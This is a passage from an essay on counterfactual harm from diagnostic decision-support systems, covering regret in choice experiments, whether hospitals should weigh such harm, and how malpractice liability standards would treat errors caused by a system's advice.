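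One could reply that people do care about what would have happened. Koch and colleagues cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which most people preferred a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. No utility based only on the amount of money can explain both choices, since the second pair is the first with every chance divided by four. A utility that includes regret can explain them, because someone who gambles in the first choice and gets nothing knows she gave up a guaranteed $3,000.

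These experiments show how people choose, but not how a hospital should choose for them. Regret also requires knowing something about the alternative. A patient whose doctor saw the advice before forming an opinion will never learn whether the system misled the doctor. But if the doctor recorded a correct diagnosis and then changed it, both of them can find out. The doctor may then stop trusting the system and make errors it would have prevented. Those errors would be a real consequence of the harm, but they would show up in average accuracy if researchers followed the doctors for long enough.

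Koch and colleagues conclude that statisticians should find the best decision for a given utility and state how uncertain it is, but shouldn't tell decision makers which utility to adopt. If a hospital gives counterfactual harm a positive weight, the patients who would face the extra errors have a claim to be consulted.

The cause of an error matters most after it has happened, when a patient seeks compensation. On one reading of American malpractice law that Sarvet and Stensrud discuss, a doctor is liable only if it was certain at the time of treatment that the patient would have done well without the doctor's action and badly with it. If both results are certain, ordinary probabilities are enough to establish liability, without an estimate of the overlap. A court that accepted "more likely than not" would need the probability that this error would not have occurred without the system. For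 system B that probability was one in three, so a patient who knew only the averages would lose.
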